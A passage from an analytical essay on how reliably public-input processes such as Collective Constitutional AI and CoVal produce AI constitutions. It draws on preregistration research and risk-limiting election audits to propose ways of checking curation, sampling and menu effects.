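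For a statement with 85% support, 0.17 standard deviations is about 6 points, so the invented spread is a reasonable guess. It is still only a guess, because Huber and colleagues measured the effect of a treatment, not the level of support for a statement, and nearly everyone may agree that an AI should be honest however the menu presents the idea.

*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many times larger a study's standard error would be if it included the variation between populations, designs or analyses. The median factor was 1.08 for populations, 3.36 for designs and 4.08 for analyses. If the same holds for public input, changing the menu or the curation could change the results more than recruiting from a different population.

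The evidence is thin, though. The figure for designs comes from 11 estimates in two papers, one of them Huber and colleagues' study, and the figure for analyses comes from five estimates. The factor also grows with sample size, because a larger sample has a smaller standard error, which must be multiplied by more to cover the same spread. In the invented example, with the same spread between menus, the factor would be 2.2 with 139 votes and 5.4 with 1,000.

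### Random assignment to option sets

The formula suggests a design much like Huber and colleagues'. The organisers publish rules for an acceptable menu, ask several independent teams to write one, and assign participants to the menus at random. If each team recruited its own participants instead, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the menus or from the people. The organisers then apply the same moderation and scoring rules to every menu and report the average support for each idea and how much support varies between menus. Including a few identical statements in every menu would provide a check that does not require anyone to judge whether two differently worded statements express the same idea.

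A process with the resources of Collective Constitutional AI could give each of four menus about 250 people and 9,600 votes. With 275 statements per menu, each statement would get only about 35 votes, and the standard error of a GAC near the cut-off would double to about 0.10. To keep 139 votes per statement, the organisers would have to cut each menu to about 70 statements, a substantial loss for a process meant to let the public raise its own ideas.

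The design takes much less work when a language model writes the responses that people rank. For CoVal, Hitzig and colleagues could have drawn several random sets of four responses per prompt, instead of one, and assigned each participant to one set, with little extra writing. *Description, prediction and causation* describes a proposal called "radical randomization" that takes this idea further. Researchers run many tiny experiments, each with different materials or settings, and combine them in one statistical model. Each experiment is too small to be informative alone, but together they show whether a result holds across those differences.

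Several menus help less if they all lean the same way. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the menu variance comes from a slant that every menu in the study has in common. The variance is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\sigma_m^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big)+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{mn}$$

If $\rho$ is one half, four menus of 250 people give an error of 4.9 points rather than 3.2, and adding menus cannot reduce it below 4.2. Comparing the menus would not reveal the slant, because it shifts all their results together.

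Language models have such a slant. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested 21 of them and found that their usual answers in English favoured secular values and self-expression. This range covered only 41% of the preferences people expressed. When a model wrote four separate responses to a prompt, on average 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

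In the experiments with an artificial judge whose preferences were fixed, training on ordinary menus from 21 models mostly failed to teach a model those preferences, while training on deliberately varied menus from a single model worked much better. Organisers who want independent menus should therefore vary the instructions and the people writing them, as well as the language model.

### The scale of real projects

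*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes two large collections of preferences. One is a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, recruited by the polling company YouGov. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses: a balanced one, two that expressed opposing values and a language model's default answer. The other is Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same countries, who chose among deliberately varied responses. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of their choice.

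The table compares the collections as if each judgement were a yes-or-no vote with 85% support.

| Collection | People | Judgements per item | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | About 139 per statement | 3.0 points |
| CoVal | About 1,000 | About 17 per ready-made criterion | 8.7 points |
| YouGov survey | 15,000 | About 5,000 per prompt | 0.5 points |
| Community Alignment, shared prompts | 3,603 | At least 10 per prompt | Up to 11.3 points |

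CoVal and Community Alignment include many people but spread them over many prompts. This suits training or testing a model across a wide range of subjects, but it makes the result for any one prompt unreliable. If 60% of the population prefers one response to another, most of a 17-person panel will prefer the less popular response about 20% of the time. For questions about stability, the useful part of Community Alignment is mainly the 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. Each of the other prompts has only one person's choice, which can't be used to distinguish disagreement from chance.

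The YouGov survey has very little sampling error, but like the others, it used only one menu of four responses per prompt. A different menu might have changed the results by far more than half a point. Random differences between menus partly cancel out across a dataset, so an average over CoVal's 986 prompts is more reliable than a conclusion about a single topic such as universal basic income, although averaging does not remove a slant shared by all the menus.

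### Opt-in samples and small minorities

All these calculations assume that participants are a random sample of the population, but none of these projects had one. Participants chose to join a survey panel or take paid work, and they may differ from people who did not. A larger sample does not reduce any resulting bias. If volunteers are 3 points more favourable to an idea than the public, the total error from bias and sampling is about 3.2 points with 1,000 people and 3.0 with 15,000.

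Matching a sample to the population on known characteristics helps only as far as those characteristics explain people's views. Huang and colleagues could not match their sample by race because they relied on their survey company's records. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes the subsets of the annotators' data only as "balanced" on age, gender and ethnicity, but calls the YouGov survey nationally representative because YouGov also matched education and region.

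Anthropic's filter for familiarity with generative AI raises a similar problem. Huang and colleagues expected it to cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. If the filter excluded the other 42%, and their rate of agreement with a statement was 10 points lower than that of the people admitted, support among all adults would be about 4 points lower than the sample showed. The filter may have excluded more than 42%, since having heard of ChatGPT was not enough to pass it. This difference is an error only if the developer claims that its results represent all US adults.

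For small minorities, sampling error alone is large. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about 50 members in Collective Constitutional AI and cast about seven of the 139 votes on a typical statement. If 85% of the group supported the statement, the standard error for the group would be 13.5 points. To test whether the group's support was equivalent to within 10 points across two runs, organisers would need about 31,500 participants per run if they recruited from the whole population. They could get the same precision by recruiting 1,600 members of the group directly, and could give those members' votes less weight when calculating results for the whole population.

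Comparisons between groups have the same limit. Watson and colleagues calculated that showing a model detects disease equally well in two groups takes about 900 patients when the groups are the same size, but about 2,600 when one group makes up only 10% of the total.

GAC has this weakness because it gives a small opinion group as much influence as a large one. If the 139 voters divide into groups of 120 and 19, the standard error of the GAC rises from 0.05 to 0.07, and most of that error comes from the smaller group. Protecting minorities in this way reduces precision, but organisers can limit the loss by showing each statement to more members of the smaller group. Polis's opinion groups may not match any demographic minority, so a stable GAC does not show that a particular community's views are stable.

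More votes from a minority will not help if the menu leaves out what its members care about. For example, a disabled person who uses a screen reader may want the AI to describe images in a particular way, but nobody can vote for that until someone adds it to the menu. If members of the group wrote at least one menu, organisers could see whether new principles emerged and how much support they had among everyone else.

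## Preregistration: fixing design choices before the votes are seen

A developer with a fixed equivalence margin can still decide, after seeing the votes, whom to exclude, which statements to merge and which comparisons to publish. Each decision may be easy to defend, but if the developer knows which principles each option would produce, the result may reflect the developer's preferences more than the participants' views.

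Preregistration is meant to prevent this. A team publishes a time-stamped plan of its design and analysis before it sees the data, so readers can compare what the team did with what it intended. Leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials in advance since 2005, and many psychologists have since adopted the practice.

### How honest choices produce false results

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions that researchers can make in several acceptable ways. To show how these decisions can produce a false finding, they played songs to students and reported that those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than those who heard another song. Everything in the report was true, but it left out a third song, ten other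 measures, and the fact that the researchers had checked the results after about every ten participants. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04) only after adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

They then simulated experiments with no real effect. A researcher who makes every decision in advance should find a significant result 5% of the time.

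| Freedom the researcher uses | False positives |
|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Ten more people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender or not | 11.7% |
| Dropping one of three conditions or not | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

All of this can happen without bad intent. Simmons and colleagues assumed that most researchers are honest, but that people facing an unclear decision tend to persuade themselves that the convenient option is the right one.

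An AI developer will welcome some results more than others, such as high agreement or a constitution that resembles one it has already trained on, even if it isn't looking for a significant p-value. Suppose its staff like a statement with an average GAC of 0.70, which has about a 32% chance of passing Anthropic's cut-off through sampling error. If they could try four defensible scoring rules, and chance affected each independently, at least one rule would include the statement 79% of the time. Rules applied to the same votes will often agree, so the real figure would be between 32% and 79%.

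### How well researchers keep to their plans

Researchers often depart from registered plans and seldom say so. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined earlier reviews, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, the main result a study sets out to measure, and 50% to 75% had one in a secondary outcome. Many of the reviews didn't record whether researchers had disclosed the changes, so these figures don't measure concealment.

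Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, compared every version of the registry entries for 292 German trials with the published papers. In 161 of the trials, researchers had changed a primary outcome at some point, and only two of those papers mentioned it. In 14% of all 292 trials, the latest registry entry matched the paper, and only the older versions showed the change.

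The most recent studies still find that trials often change their outcomes. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, October 2026) found substantive changes in 51 of 54 trials, about 90% of them undisclosed. Many of the changes only made an outcome more specific, but nearly half of the trials had changed a primary outcome in a way likely to affect how people interpret the result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed the wider literature and estimated that about a third of trials had discrepancies.

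Psychologists are not much better at following their preregistered plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 early preregistered studies and found that 24 had at least one deviation that the researchers had not fully disclosed. They counted small deviations as well as large ones, so this doesn't mean that 24 of the conclusions were wrong.

The closest parallel to public input is probably meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Meta-analysts and the people who curate a public constitution both have to sort material that others wrote and that they can't fully foresee. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 registered meta-analyses and found that all of them departed from their plans. The median was nine deviations, eight of them undisclosed. The median plan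 covered only 13 of the 23 decisions that the researchers looked for. Only 18% of the plans explained how to handle several results from the same study, a problem similar to handling duplicate statements in public input.

It is less clear whether preregistration makes results more reliable. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but showed no sign of less searching for significant results. In parapsychology, however, *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) found significant results in 16% of preregistered studies and 46.6% of others. But researchers chose whether to preregister, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

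*Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* found that a detailed form produced plans that left less room for later choices, and that peer-reviewed plans left less room still. Yet 14 of the 19 resulting papers contained undeclared deviations. Giving reviewers the registration may not be enough, since one experiment at medical journals found that it made no difference. A developer that registers a plan should therefore appoint somebody to compare it, item by item, with the final report.

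### A draft registration

A registration for a public-input process could look like this. The entries are illustrations, not recommended values.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Population | US adults from one named survey panel, with quotas for age, gender, income and region, and the exact screening questions |
| Sample size | 1,000 people per run; voting closes when the last one finishes, whatever the results |
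| Seed statements | Two outside teams each write 21 seeds, three on each of seven listed topics |
| Generator | The name and version of any language model used, with its full instructions and settings |
| Moderation | Six grounds for removal, each with examples of statements to remove and to keep; doubtful statements stay in |
| Merging | Merge two statements only if nobody could reasonably accept one and reject the other |
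| Selection | The 95 ideas with the highest GAC, counting a pass as not agreeing |
| Alternative analyses | Leave out passes; fix the number of opinion groups at two, then three; use a second team's merges |
| Margin | At least 90% of the principles reappear in each comparison |
| Failure | A stated consequence for a principle, or a whole list, that misses the margin |

The developer would post the plan on an independent registry after any pilot and before recruiting participants for the main vote. The plan should fix the sample size, because a team that watches the scores could otherwise end the vote when a favoured statement passes the cut-off. It should also fix the version of the generator, because a different base model can produce different proposals, as OpenAI acknowledged of its own process. Companies withdraw old models, so the plan should name a replacement and require the team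 to save every output.

The alternative analyses serve the same purpose as the sensitivity analyses that drug companies plan in advance. Without a registered list, a team could try ten analyses, find that the constitution holds up in five, and publish only those five.

Examples are useful because people can interpret short rules differently. When three members of Holst's team compared registry entries with papers, their agreement before discussion was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had a written classification of changes, so moderators with a one-line definition of "irrelevant" would probably disagree more.

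### What Anthropic fixed in advance

Collective Constitutional AI met part of this standard. Huang and colleagues based their moderation criteria on existing Polis guidelines and set them before the vote, but acknowledged that applying them took judgement. For example, the moderators removed a statement that the AI should be up to date with current events, because a constitution cannot give a model new information. Yet the finished constitution includes a principle about learning from mistakes, which a constitution also cannot make a model do, at least beyond a single conversation. Registering an example or two might have settled such cases in advance.

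They also labelled possible seeds by type, such as promoting good behaviour, concerning rights or being potentially controversial, and aimed for a relatively even spread. Of the 21 they chose, eight are labelled "controversial" and three "rights". That balance may be sensible, but "relatively even" would also have allowed many others, so a registration would have to give the number of each type.

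Huang and colleagues say that selecting, merging and rewording statements all introduced researcher degrees of freedom. They considered other ways to select principles, including using a different cut-off, giving principles with more support more weight in training, and matching the number of principles in Anthropic's constitution rather than the number of ideas. They do not say whether they settled on their rule before seeing the votes. The target of 95 ideas came from Anthropic's existing constitution, so they could not easily have adjusted it to suit the results. But two people split the public's statements into ideas by hand, and splitting them more finely would have reached 95 sooner and left out some of the lower-scoring statements.

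The merges would have been the hardest part to preregister. The team combined "AI should be reliable" with "AI should be honest", although an honest AI can often be wrong. Yet the finished constitution has separate principles for choosing the response closest to the truth and choosing the most truthful one. The example rule in the table would have kept the first pair apart and probably merged the second.

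To limit their own influence, Huang and colleagues had several people work independently, kept rewording to a minimum, and published the votes and the code. Simmons and colleagues doubted that publishing data solves the problem, because few readers will repeat an analysis to find out which choices mattered. The Anthropic data have still been useful, for instance in showing how close some statements came to the cut-off. But they can't show whether the team tried another rule first. Only a plan dated before the team saw the votes could show that.

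### Contributions that nobody can foresee

Organisers might object that curators need to use their judgement because the public's contributions are unpredictable. No plan could have anticipated every statement that Anthropic's participants submitted.

A plan can still say what to do if a certain kind of statement appears, such as "If a statement asks for something the model cannot do, keep it in the vote and mark it as infeasible." The condition has to be specific. Cro, Forbes and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses*, compared 89 trials in leading medical journals with their published plans and found unexplained discrepancies in 61%. They counted it as a discrepancy when a plan left the researchers to choose a method after seeing the data. "Merge similar statements where appropriate" would fall short of that standard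 because it lets organisers decide what is appropriate after seeing the statements. Organisers can write better rules by practising on submissions from a pilot.

Where judgement is unavoidable, the curators can work without seeing the votes. This would change current practice. In the Polis conversations that Gelauff collected, moderators sometimes rejected statements that people had already voted on. In Collective Constitutional AI, Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project analysed the votes and was one of the four people who turned the statements into principles, so the curation can't have been fully blind. A blinded team would receive all 275 statements in random order, without scores, and finish merging them before anybody calculated the ranking.

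Blinded curators can still read the statements, so someone who dislikes an idea can remove it or merge it into something vaguer without knowing how popular it was. Having a second team curate the same statements would help reveal this, especially if its members did not work for the developer.

Some cases will fit no rule, and the team should then depart from the plan and record the change in a log. Claesen and colleagues describe a study in which the researchers planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and reported the error. Readers can easily judge a deviation like that. In a public-input process, each log entry should give the date, the reason, whether the person deciding had seen any votes, and the result under the original rule. The final report should include the log because changes can easily go unnoticed in old versions of a registry entry, as the German trials show.

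These measures greatly weaken the objection. Curators still exercise judgement, but they can no longer steer the result towards a known outcome without leaving evidence.

### A registered choice can still be arbitrary

The second objection, that a team can register a poor choice and follow it faithfully, is harder to answer. Prieto and colleagues note that registration cannot remove a bias already in a trial's design. They also describe a reanalysis of one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding with and without the treatment, ranged from 0.23 (a large reduction) to 0.94 (almost none), and the p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. Researchers could have registered any of the eight definitions in good faith, and their conclusion would still have depended on which one they picked.

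If Anthropic had registered the 21 seeds, the 95 ideas and the use of GAC for its public constitution, readers would have evidence that it had not chosen them to suit the votes. They would still not know whether the result was robust, meaning that other seeds or another score would have produced a similar constitution.

Preregistration makes a test of robustness more credible. Simmons and colleagues asked journal reviewers to make researchers show that their results "do not hinge on arbitrary analytic decisions". Registering a list of alternative analyses commits the developer in advance to running this check and to publishing any unfavorable results. The list can be biased, though, if the developer includes only changes that it expects to make no difference. An outside reviewer should therefore be able to add analyses before the vote begins.

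A dishonest developer could also run the process in private, see what passes, and then register that plan as if it were new. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues left out meta-analyses registered less than a month before their authors submitted them to a journal, but the registration date alone would not reveal an earlier private run. The developer would also have to disclose every earlier run on the same question, as the FDA requires of companies that test a generic drug more than once.

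## Certification: what risk-limiting election audits can and cannot confirm

A published plan commits a team to its rules, but readers still have to trust that the team applied them correctly to more than a thousand statements and tens of thousands of votes. Election officials have a similar problem, because they can't prove that the software in vote-counting machines is free of errors, and counting every ballot by hand takes a lot of work. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of paper ballots by hand. Unless the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won, they go on to count all the ballots.

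### The record and the sample

A risk-limiting audit depends on a record that voters had a chance to check. In *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, Lindeman and Stark (2012) consider a paper ballot marked by the voter the best such record. Officials can't audit a paperless touchscreen machine this way, because if its software stores a vote wrongly, they have no other record to check it against. Lindeman and Stark also warn that the audit "might be mere theater" without evidence that nobody has added, altered or lost ballots since the vote.

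These conditions are part of the principle that Stark and Wagner described in their 2012 article "Evidence-Based Elections." Appel and Stark (2020) explain that under this principle, officials should find the true winner and give voters convincing evidence that they did.

To draw the sample, officials need a manifest, a list of how many ballots each box contains. They then choose ballots at random in a way that observers can check. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) has members of the public roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times. The digits form a seed, a number that a published program uses to generate the list of ballots to pull. Anyone can rerun the program with that seed and get the same list. Before the dice roll, each county must submit its vote records with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone edits the file.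 A county therefore can't change its records undetected after learning which ballots the auditors will examine.

### A test that starts from a wrong outcome

Auditors start by presuming that the reported outcome is wrong and look for evidence to reject that, just as Schuirmann's procedure for equivalence starts by presuming that equivalence doesn't hold. The risk limit is the largest probability that the audit will let a wrong reported outcome stand. With a 5% risk limit, if the reported outcome is wrong for whatever reason, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects it. This doesn't mean that the final result has a 5% chance of being wrong. The audit can't harm a correct outcome, because only a full hand count can change the result.

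In a ballot-polling audit, auditors only count the votes for each candidate on a sample of ballots. A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots because auditors compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a ballot-polling audit would need about 3,860 ballots, on average, to confirm a winner with 52% of the vote at a 10% risk limit. Under their rule for comparison audits, 120 ballots would be enough if every ballot was valid and matched its record.

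The course notes *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* derive the sample size for a comparison audit. If the auditors find no discrepancies, they can stop after

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln\!\left(1-\dfrac{\mu}{2\gamma}\right)}$$

ballots. Here $\alpha$ is the risk limit, and $\mu$ is the diluted margin, the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast, including blank and invalid ones. The constant $\gamma$ is slightly larger than 1, and Lindeman and Stark use 1.03905.

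Suppose the reported winner leads by 2% of the ballots cast. The worst error on one ballot is recording a vote for the runner-up as a vote for the winner, which changes the lead by two votes. If the reported winner didn't win, at least 1% of the ballots must contain an error of that size, or a larger share must contain smaller errors. A random ballot then matches its record at most 99% of the time, and the chance that $n$ ballots all match is at most $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% at 299 ballots. Including $\gamma$ raises the sample size to 310, and a slightly more cautious approximation, $2\gamma\ln(1/\alpha)/\mu$, gives about 311. With a 10% risk limit, the same approximation reproduces Lindeman and Stark's rule of 4.8 divided by the diluted margin, or 240 ballots.

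The extra ballots make the audit more tolerant of mistakes. If $\gamma$ were 1, a single two-vote error in the sample would force a full hand count. With $\gamma$ at 1.03905, the same error raises the required sample from 310 to about 650. A one-vote error, such as a faint mark for the runner-up that the machine missed, raises it to about 380. The number of ballots cast affects the formula only through the margin, so 310 ballots are enough for a town or a large state with the same margin. Halving the margin roughly doubles the sample.

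Auditors can check the evidence after every ballot and stop as soon as it is strong enough. With an ordinary test, this would produce extra false results, as it did for the simulated researchers who added ten more people whenever their first test failed. The audit avoids this problem by assigning each ballot a number and multiplying the numbers. The product works like the e-values that Koobs and Koning use for equivalence margins, so if the reported outcome is wrong, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however often the auditors check.

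### Colorado, Georgia and Texas

No US state required risk-limiting audits in 2012. Colorado began them statewide in 2017, according to Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws*. The Colorado Secretary of State must publish the risk limit at least 32 days before an election, and it can't exceed 5% for comparison audits of statewide contests. The limit for 2025 was 3%, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-limit Set for the 2025 Coordinated Election*. The major parties nominate the auditors, and people who resolved unclear ballots in an election normally can't audit it. The November 2026 audit found no discrepancies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

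In 2022, Georgia law required an audit of one race, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2022) reported that Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger chose his own win, which had the widest margin of any statewide race. He declined to audit the much closer US Senate race, which was going to a runoff. Officials counted more than 231,000 ballot cards for the audit, while Stark (2023) calculates that a newer method could have required only about 1,300. Georgia checked whole batches of ballots, but a sample of 100 single ballots can be almost as informative as a sample of 100 entire precincts.

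Georgia audited 20 contests in November 2026, including every statewide and congressional race. Auditing all of those races answers the complaint about choosing an easy one, but it took considerable work. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that officials counted more than a million ballots by hand.

Texas began its first mandatory audit the same month, under a 2021 law. The Texas Secretary of State's office says 16 states use such audits (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). The reported winner of the Texas Senate race led by 12 points. At that margin, a comparison audit with a 5% risk limit needs to check only about 50 ballots if they all match their recorded votes.

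Some critics in Texas objected that the audit would examine only a fraction of the votes, but a small sample can confirm a result with a wide margin. One of them, the former CBS correspondent Lara Logan, also wanted checks on voters' citizenship and addresses. She offered no evidence that ineligible people had voted, but the audit would not detect it if they had. Auditors take the ballots in the box as given and check only whether the machines counted them correctly.

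The audits that Colorado and Georgia completed in 2026 confirmed the reported winners. They show that officials can run such audits on a large scale, but they provide little evidence of how the method performs when the reported winner actually lost. The case that an audit would catch such an error rests on the mathematics and the quality of the paper record.

### A recoding audit of the curation

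For a public-input process, the equivalent of the paper record is the raw statements, the votes, and a log that gives the reason for every removal, merge and rewording. The raw statements are a good record because participants typed them and could see what they had written. The votes are a weaker record because Polis stores them in its own database with no independent copy, like votes cast on a paperless touchscreen. Organisers could improve on this by sending participants a copy of their votes when they finish, and later asking a random sample to confirm that the published file matches their copy.

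The organisers would also need an accurate manifest, because errors in it could make the risk limit wrong. An auditor of Collective Constitutional AI would therefore have to reconcile its inconsistent totals for votes and statements before drawing a sample.

Checking the arithmetic doesn't require a sample at all, since a computer can recalculate every GAC from the votes. Sampling could save work on the steps that involve human judgement. An audit of the moderation might go like this:

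1. When voting closes, the organisers publish hashes of the raw statements, the votes and the curation log.
2. They roll dice in public to draw a random sample of removed statements, and mix in some that the moderators kept.
3. Two coders who took no part in the moderation apply the registered criteria to each statement, without seeing the moderators' decisions or any scores.
4. An auditor compares their decisions with the log. If the errors could have changed which principles were selected, the coders go through every statement.

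Step 2 includes kept statements because the coders would otherwise know that the moderators had removed every statement they were reading. The coders should also work from participants' original wording. Colorado has a similar rule for election audits. If officials copied a damaged or unreadable ballot before scanning, the auditors must examine the original.

Checking a small sample wouldn't be enough, because one wrongly removed statement might have earned a place among Anthropic's 95 ideas, whereas one misread ballot can't overturn a lead of thousands. Anthropic's moderators removed about 850 of the 1,127 submissions. To have a 95% chance of catching a single wrongful removal, the coders would have to check 95% of the removed statements, so they might as well check them all. At one minute per statement, that would take each coder about 14 hours, which is little work compared with recruiting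 1,002 people and training a model.

Sampling becomes useful if the developer states how much error it will tolerate. Suppose the developer will accept the list if wrongful removals kept out fewer than ten ideas. If the coders check 220 of the removed statements and find no errors, the developer can reject the hypothesis that ten or more ideas were kept out, at a 5% risk limit. The true risk is probably much lower, because not every wrongly removed statement would have scored well enough to be selected. In Gelauff's data, rejected statements had received less agreement than comparable ones.

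Larger projects would save more checking. For CoVal, language models helped condense the criteria for 986 prompts. If coders checked about 255 of the prompts and found no clear mistakes, OpenAI could reject the hypothesis that ten or more of the 986 contained one. CoVal would need a log of what happened to each criterion, because auditors can't check individual decisions from the finished list alone. Georgia's use of whole batches caused a similar problem.

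Auditors could treat merges the same way, using the merging rule in the registered plan. The audit should also catch simple errors in the record, such as source statements listed beside the wrong principle.

#### When coders find an error

A misread ballot still shows the correct vote, so a hand count can correct the result. A removed statement may have no votes, or only the few it received before moderators rejected it. The coders can establish that the moderators should have kept it, but not whether participants would have supported it. To correct the result, the organisers would therefore have to follow a full recoding with a vote on the restored statements.

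Errors are also harder to define in moderation. Lindeman and Stark's method assumes that each ballot has a correct interpretation under rules fixed in advance. Moderation criteria leave more room for disagreement, as with the deleted statement about reporting illegal activity. If honest coders disagreed with the moderators on 5% of the removals, a sample of 220 would contain about 11 discrepancies, and almost every audit would lead to a full recoding.

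One remedy is to count a removal as an error only when both coders independently decide that it broke the criteria, and to publish the cases where they disagree. Colorado's auditors likewise record when they can't agree unanimously on what a voter meant. Requiring agreement makes the audit less sensitive, since the coders will disagree about some real mistakes. But a long list of disagreements indicates that the written criteria left many removals open to dispute.

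### No full count across menus

Even in an election, the correct outcome is partly a legal convention. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) calls the hand count "the legal touchstone", and Colorado's statute (*C.R.S. Section 1-7-515*, Public.Law) defines an incorrect outcome as one that a full recount would contradict. A developer could adopt a similar convention by making a named panel's decisions, under written criteria, final.

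The convention does little harm in elections because careful counts of the same ballots nearly always agree. In Georgia's 2022 audit, only eight of 328 batches differed from the reported count by more than two ballots. Two panels that merged the same 275 statements would probably differ more than that, so a rule that made one panel's decisions correct by definition would hide some disagreement. The rule might still be worth having, as long as the developer reported how much the panels differed.

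No such convention can settle which menu was correct. An election audit compares a report with ballots that people have already cast, but nobody voted on the statements that different seeds would have prompted, so an auditor has no record to count. Running the process with more menus would improve the estimate of how often an idea is selected but would never produce a complete count.

Auditors also take the scoring rule as given. A perfect audit of the French election data would confirm both François Bayrou's low rank by GAC and his first place on the scores that Blair and colleagues proposed.

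The table separates what an audit could certify about a public constitution from what would need other evidence.

| Claim | Can an audit certify it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The scores follow from the recorded votes | Yes | Recalculation of every score |
| The file contains the votes that participants cast | Yes, within a risk limit | Confirmation by a random sample of participants |
| The moderators followed their written criteria | Yes, where independent coders agree | Blind recoding |
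| The participants represent the public | No | Recruitment records and comparison with a random sample |
| Other acceptable menus would give a similar list | No | Further runs with those menus |
| The menu contained the right options | No | Arguments about what the process should have asked |

Readers could easily take "certified" to cover the whole table, so a developer should certify a narrow statement, for example that these 75 principles follow from the votes of 1,002 people on these 275 statements under these published rules. Calling the result a "certified public constitution" would claim much more than the auditors had checked.

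### Borrowing the escalation rule

Escalation is the part of the method most worth borrowing. Election auditors have less discretion than drug companies and regulators, who discuss a trial's sensitivity analysis when it gives an awkward result. In Colorado, auditors have to continue until they meet the risk limit or have counted every ballot, so officials can't declare the result sound based on an inconclusive sample. In a public-input process, the same rule would require the developer to collect more votes if an equivalence test was inconclusive. This gives the developer a reason to run a careful process, because sloppy work leads to a larger audit.

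The rule also directs more effort to close results than to those with wide margins, which Colorado's legislature gave as a reason for the law in 2009. In a constitution, a principle with a GAC of 0.95 would stay in despite many small mistakes in the record, but one bad merge might be enough to remove "The AI should be kind", at about 0.73. Auditors could start with the merges and removals that affect statements near the cut-off, as long as they also checked a random sample of the rest.

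Escalation works only if the result can still change. Colorado completes its audits before results become final, and the outcome of any recount is binding. Free Speech For People (2025), a campaign group, criticises Michigan for certifying elections based on computerised totals and auditing them months later. Similarly, a developer that audited its curation after releasing the model could publish the errors, but correcting them would mean training the model again. The audit should therefore take place after the list of principles is final and before training starts.

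A developer who finds wrongly removed statements in the sample needs to do the full recoding rather than restore only those statements. The course notes *Auditing Elections* explain that correcting an election outcome likewise takes a full manual tally, because statistical evidence alone can't overturn it. If the coders found three wrongful removals among 220 statements, there would probably be eight or nine more among the roughly 630 they hadn't checked. Restoring only the three would favour ideas that happened to be in the random sample.

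The choice of what to audit also matters, as Raffensperger's choice did in 2022. A developer that could pick the steps might have the auditors recalculate the scores, where mistakes are least likely, and skip the moderation, no matter who employs the auditors. The registered plan should either list the steps to audit or have them chosen by rolling dice.

Organisers could apply a version of the rule to menus too. If the first two menus produced lists that differed by more than the equivalence margin, they would run a third and a fourth, up to a maximum fixed in advance. With e-values, they could add menus one at a time without raising the error rate, as long as each new comparison used new menus and new people. An election audit can escalate to a full count, which settles the outcome, but organisers who reached their maximum number of menus might still not know whether the result was stable.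 The plan would therefore also have to specify what happens to an unresolved result.

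## Sensitivity auditing: questioning the assumptions of the whole process

Researchers who study the use of mathematical models in public policy developed sensitivity auditing partly to detect when the organisers of a process have asked the wrong question. An election audit cannot detect this because it takes the candidates as given, and neither can a sensitivity analysis in a drug trial, because it keeps the estimand fixed.

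A sensitivity analysis tests only the assumptions that analysts have listed. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) describes sensitivity auditing as an extension of this analysis to the entire modelling process, including motives, power relations and hidden assumptions. An auditor also asks who framed the question, what they left off the list and whose interests the model serves. In a public-input process, an analyst might recalculate the scores with a different cut-off, while an auditor would also ask why the organisers turned some people away and let the public decide only some matters.

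### The seven rules

*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) sets out seven rules for such an audit. The title comes from an Italian novel in which a man protests at a priest who is trying to confuse him with Latin. Saltelli and colleagues think mathematics is sometimes used to confuse people in the same way in policy debates. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) applies the rules to rankings and indicators too, so they suit a score such as GAC.

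| Rule | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|
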